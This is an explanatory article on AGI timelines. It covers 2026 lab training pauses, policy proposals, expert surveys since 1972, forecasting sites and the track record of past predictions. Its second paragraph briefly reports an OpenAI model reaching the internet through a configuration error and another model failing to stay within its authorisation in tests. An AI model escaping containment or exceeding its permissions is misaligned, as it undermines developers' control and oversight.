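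Opposition came just as quickly. Two days later Donald Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put him on loudspeaker. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because it might help China, and that Huang told him he was right. Huang has an interest in the matter because Nvidia sells the chips. But he also said that a laboratory could pause its own work if it felt it was losing control, and he told CBS that speed shouldn't mean releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports.

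OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again later in September, after one of them got onto the internet through a configuration error. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI had released that model's successor, Astra 6.2, by late November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month that METR reported the doubling of its pace.

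On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January at the earliest. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and UA.News reports that he will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

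These delays are short. If the time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. A compulsory waiting period could slow progress more. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If each new model depended entirely on help from the last, the wait would cut that pace to between a third and two-fifths. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep using older models during the wait.

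OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base its capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. A limit set well above human ability wouldn't delay AGI, which only has to match people. OpenAI also wants companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold, which could delay AGI if the safeguards are hard to build.

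Only a lasting, enforced halt would add decades, and neither company has asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz also doubts that the independent evaluators are getting the access the companies promised.

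A law that slows AI development is somewhat more likely than it was in September. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The law would not cover developers in China, which is why Amodei's plan also depends on an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments.

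## What do surveys say, and how have earlier forecasts turned out?

Well-informed people's forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the 2050s. Someone who can't judge all their arguments might prefer to go by what experts as a group think. Researchers have been surveying experts on this since 1972, so we can now check some of the answers.

### Surveys since 1972

In a survey published in 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Roughly equal numbers chose 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the middle answer was 50 years, or 2022.

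In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and first circulated in 2014. They questioned people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in the field, and received 170 replies.

AI Impacts has run four surveys with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports those from summer 2022. AI Impacts' latest paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, when reasoning models were only a few months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the paper's main dates.

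| Survey | Asked in | Respondents | Event | Median date | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michie | 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | Not asked |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | A machine that does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 (2050 for the most cited authors) | Not asked |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | About 2136 |
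| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2059 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |

Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and respondents to the latest one, only eight years later, expected it in 18. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

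For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups had responded at similar rates.

A more serious problem is that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. A survey with more company staff would therefore probably have given earlier dates,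 though not necessarily more accurate ones, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join such a company, and many of its staff own shares in it.

### The 56-year gap

Survey respondents in 2024 predicted that full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, would come 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines could do every task, although machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

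Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected machines that outperform people at everything, including AI research, to go almost unused for generations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the date for full automation is later because automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation works only if many of them ignored the instruction.

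The order of the questions may explain more of the difference. AI Impacts put the HLMI and full-automation questions to different groups, chosen at random from the same sample. The full-automation group first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but it would explain why similar groups of researchers gave dates decades apart for nearly the same event.

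The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves requires several judgement calls. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the date when the group's chance reaches 50% falls before 2040, but the median is 40%, which puts that date after 2040. In 2016 the median respondent's estimate for full automation was 100 years, while averaging the fitted curves gave about 120.

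The change between surveys is better evidence than any one date because the questions' wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 17 years earlier and the full-automation date 66 years earlier.

### Panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

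These medians hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from differences between experts. They also noted that most of the forecasts fell far short of predictions by the heads of AI companies.

In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with at least 1,800 forecasters on each question. At the start of 2022, the median for weakly general AI was in the early 2040s. The median for the first general AI system, the harder of the two, was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

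The forecast date for the harder question has become slightly later since then, even though AI has improved faster than most people expected. The questions' detailed requirements may be part of the reason. The harder question requires a system to assemble a model car, and progress in programming helps little with that. The easier question requires a Turing test of a type associated with the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. If nobody runs such a test, its forecast date has to keep moving later, however capable the models become.

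A small recent poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and another 19% in three to five years. But 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe this and also think that AGI already exists or is at most five years away. The sample is too small to compare with the AI Impacts surveys, but it suggests that researchers' views may have changed a lot since December 2024.

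### How much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is real?

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI in 2050. The two groups gave these dates for different events, at different times and under different conditions. The table makes the dates more comparable one step at a time.

| | AI Futures Project | Institute's experts | Gap |
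| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates as published | 2027 | 2050 | 23 years |
| Use a similar event for both | 2028 | 2050 | 22 years |
| Go back to forecasts from early 2026 for both | 2031 | 2050 | 19 years |
| Drop the condition that AGI comes before 2100 | 2031 | 2057 | 26 years |

The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that a similar event, AI matching top experts in every field, will happen before 2028. Its members expect this soon after AI research is automated, so forecasting it instead of automated research adds only about a year. Someone who doubts that AI skilled at research would quickly become skilled at everything else would add more.

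Eli Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 before the group's revision in November, which shifted it by about three years.

The experts' forecast assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which makes the gap between it and the AI Futures Project's forecast look smaller than it is. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is only 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. Dropping that assumption would narrow the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

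Differences in the event being forecast and in when people were asked explain about four of the 23 years, and most of the rest is real disagreement. Even if the experts have since moved their date as far as Lifland moved his, their median is still in the 2040s. The choice of experts and questions also seems to matter a lot. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for HLMI, which includes physical work, while the panel gave 2050 for an event that doesn't include it.

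### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

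The early forecasters had seen programs prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, which are hard for people, and assumed that tasks people find easier would follow. But seeing, walking and understanding a children's story turned out to be much harder to program. The forecasters also had no way to measure how far they had to go. The fastest computer of 1965 did about three million calculations a second, and Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is roughly 300 million times higher.

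Michie's respondents were more cautious than Simon, and their forecasts were far better. By most definitions, those who chose more than 50 years were right, but the median of 2022 was too early and the third or so who chose 20 years were badly wrong.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and current predictions closely resembled those that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is soon enough to interest people, but late enough that they will probably have forgotten the prediction.

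The forecasts that now fall in the suspicious range are the cautious ones, although critics usually cite this finding against people who expect AGI soon. In 2024, the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI 18 years away, and in 2026 the Institute's experts put AGI 24 years away. The AI Futures Project's forecast is for next year, so people can soon check it. If survey respondents were in the habit of saying "twenty years", the distance would have stayed constant, but in the AI Impacts surveys it fell from 45 years to 18.

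### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so, including his own, with what happened. Todd is a founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the Institute's panel.

| What | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
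| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
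| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so most people missed by more. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

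The mathematics forecast looks the furthest off. OpenAI's result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians may take years to check it, but if it is correct, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October, though that is also OpenAI's claim. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a problem of this kind by 2040. A confirmed result wouldn't make that forecast wrong, but few of the experts who gave it can have expected a solution so soon.

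Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the past year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, and so does a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects the next to add two more points will guess far too low. A model needs fewer than ten doublings of the odds to get from 2% to 94%, and each may take about as long as the last.

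Todd picked which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued publicly for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so his scoring isn't neutral. But the Institute has found much the same. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

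The forecasters were more accurate about AI's effects outside the companies. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one.

Lists of famous predictions give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts. One of the failures was Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about the same Olympiad gold medal. Even Yudkowsky had thought the event unlikely, putting the chance at 16% or a little more, while Christiano put it at 8%. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably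 worse than average, and five cases are too few to conclude much from.

### *AI 2027* and Anthropic's prediction

*AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most forecasts, and it has held up fairly well. The AI Futures Project's own grading found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By mid-2026, according to Todd, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

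In the scenario, AI matches the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, this would happen 26 to 33 months after publication, between about May 2027 and January 2028. But most of the scenario's acceleration comes after the period the group has graded, so a good score so far is only modest evidence for its later predictions.

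Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 is harder to grade because the company gave few milestones. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out a timeline that would make the prediction come true:

| By | Research engineers are faster by | AI usually completes company tasks that take an engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
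| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | |

Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row, and proposed to call the prediction false if AI obviously couldn't automate AI research by July 2027.

He also suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate how well AI performs on a company's own tasks. In March 2026 Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and half of that is at least eight hours, or a working day. By that measure AI reached the March milestone on time, about nine months before Greenblatt expected.

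Progress seems to have fallen well behind the timeline since. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of research tasks that take people two to four hours, when under the timeline they should have been completing tasks that take many months. Anthropic's agents may be better, but probably not by that much, and people were still directing the company's research. Anthropic's Slack polls showed a speed-up of more than fivefold, but they are weak evidence.

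Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than it would need to be for Anthropic's prediction to come true. He wrote beforehand that if this happened, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. He also warned against concluding too much from one miss. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", and a company that gives events a 50% chance will be wrong about half the time even if its judgement is excellent.

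In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic's own figure was just over 80%.

### What a bad record can tell us

Until AGI arrives, the only predictions of its date that we can show to be wrong are those that were too early. If it arrives in 2035, everybody who predicted 2060 will have been wrong too, but we can't know that yet. People often say that everyone who has predicted AGI has been wrong, and they could say so whether it was three years away or three hundred. Simon's failure is a good reason to distrust confidence based on a few impressive programs, but it is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

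Forecasts about benchmarks and revenue are fairer tests because they can turn out too high or too low. Their recent record justifies expecting the next benchmark result sooner than the Institute's panel does, but not expecting AGI sooner by the same number of years, because a system can do very well on benchmarks and still be unable to do most jobs. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025, so adjusting his later forecasts for the old bias would correct for it twice.

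Both optimists and sceptics have missed by more than they expected, so the best use of their record is to widen the range of dates in a forecast. When the range is wide, the chance of AGI in each period is more useful than a median date. The Institute's experts have one of the latest medians, but they still give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it comes this century. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20%.
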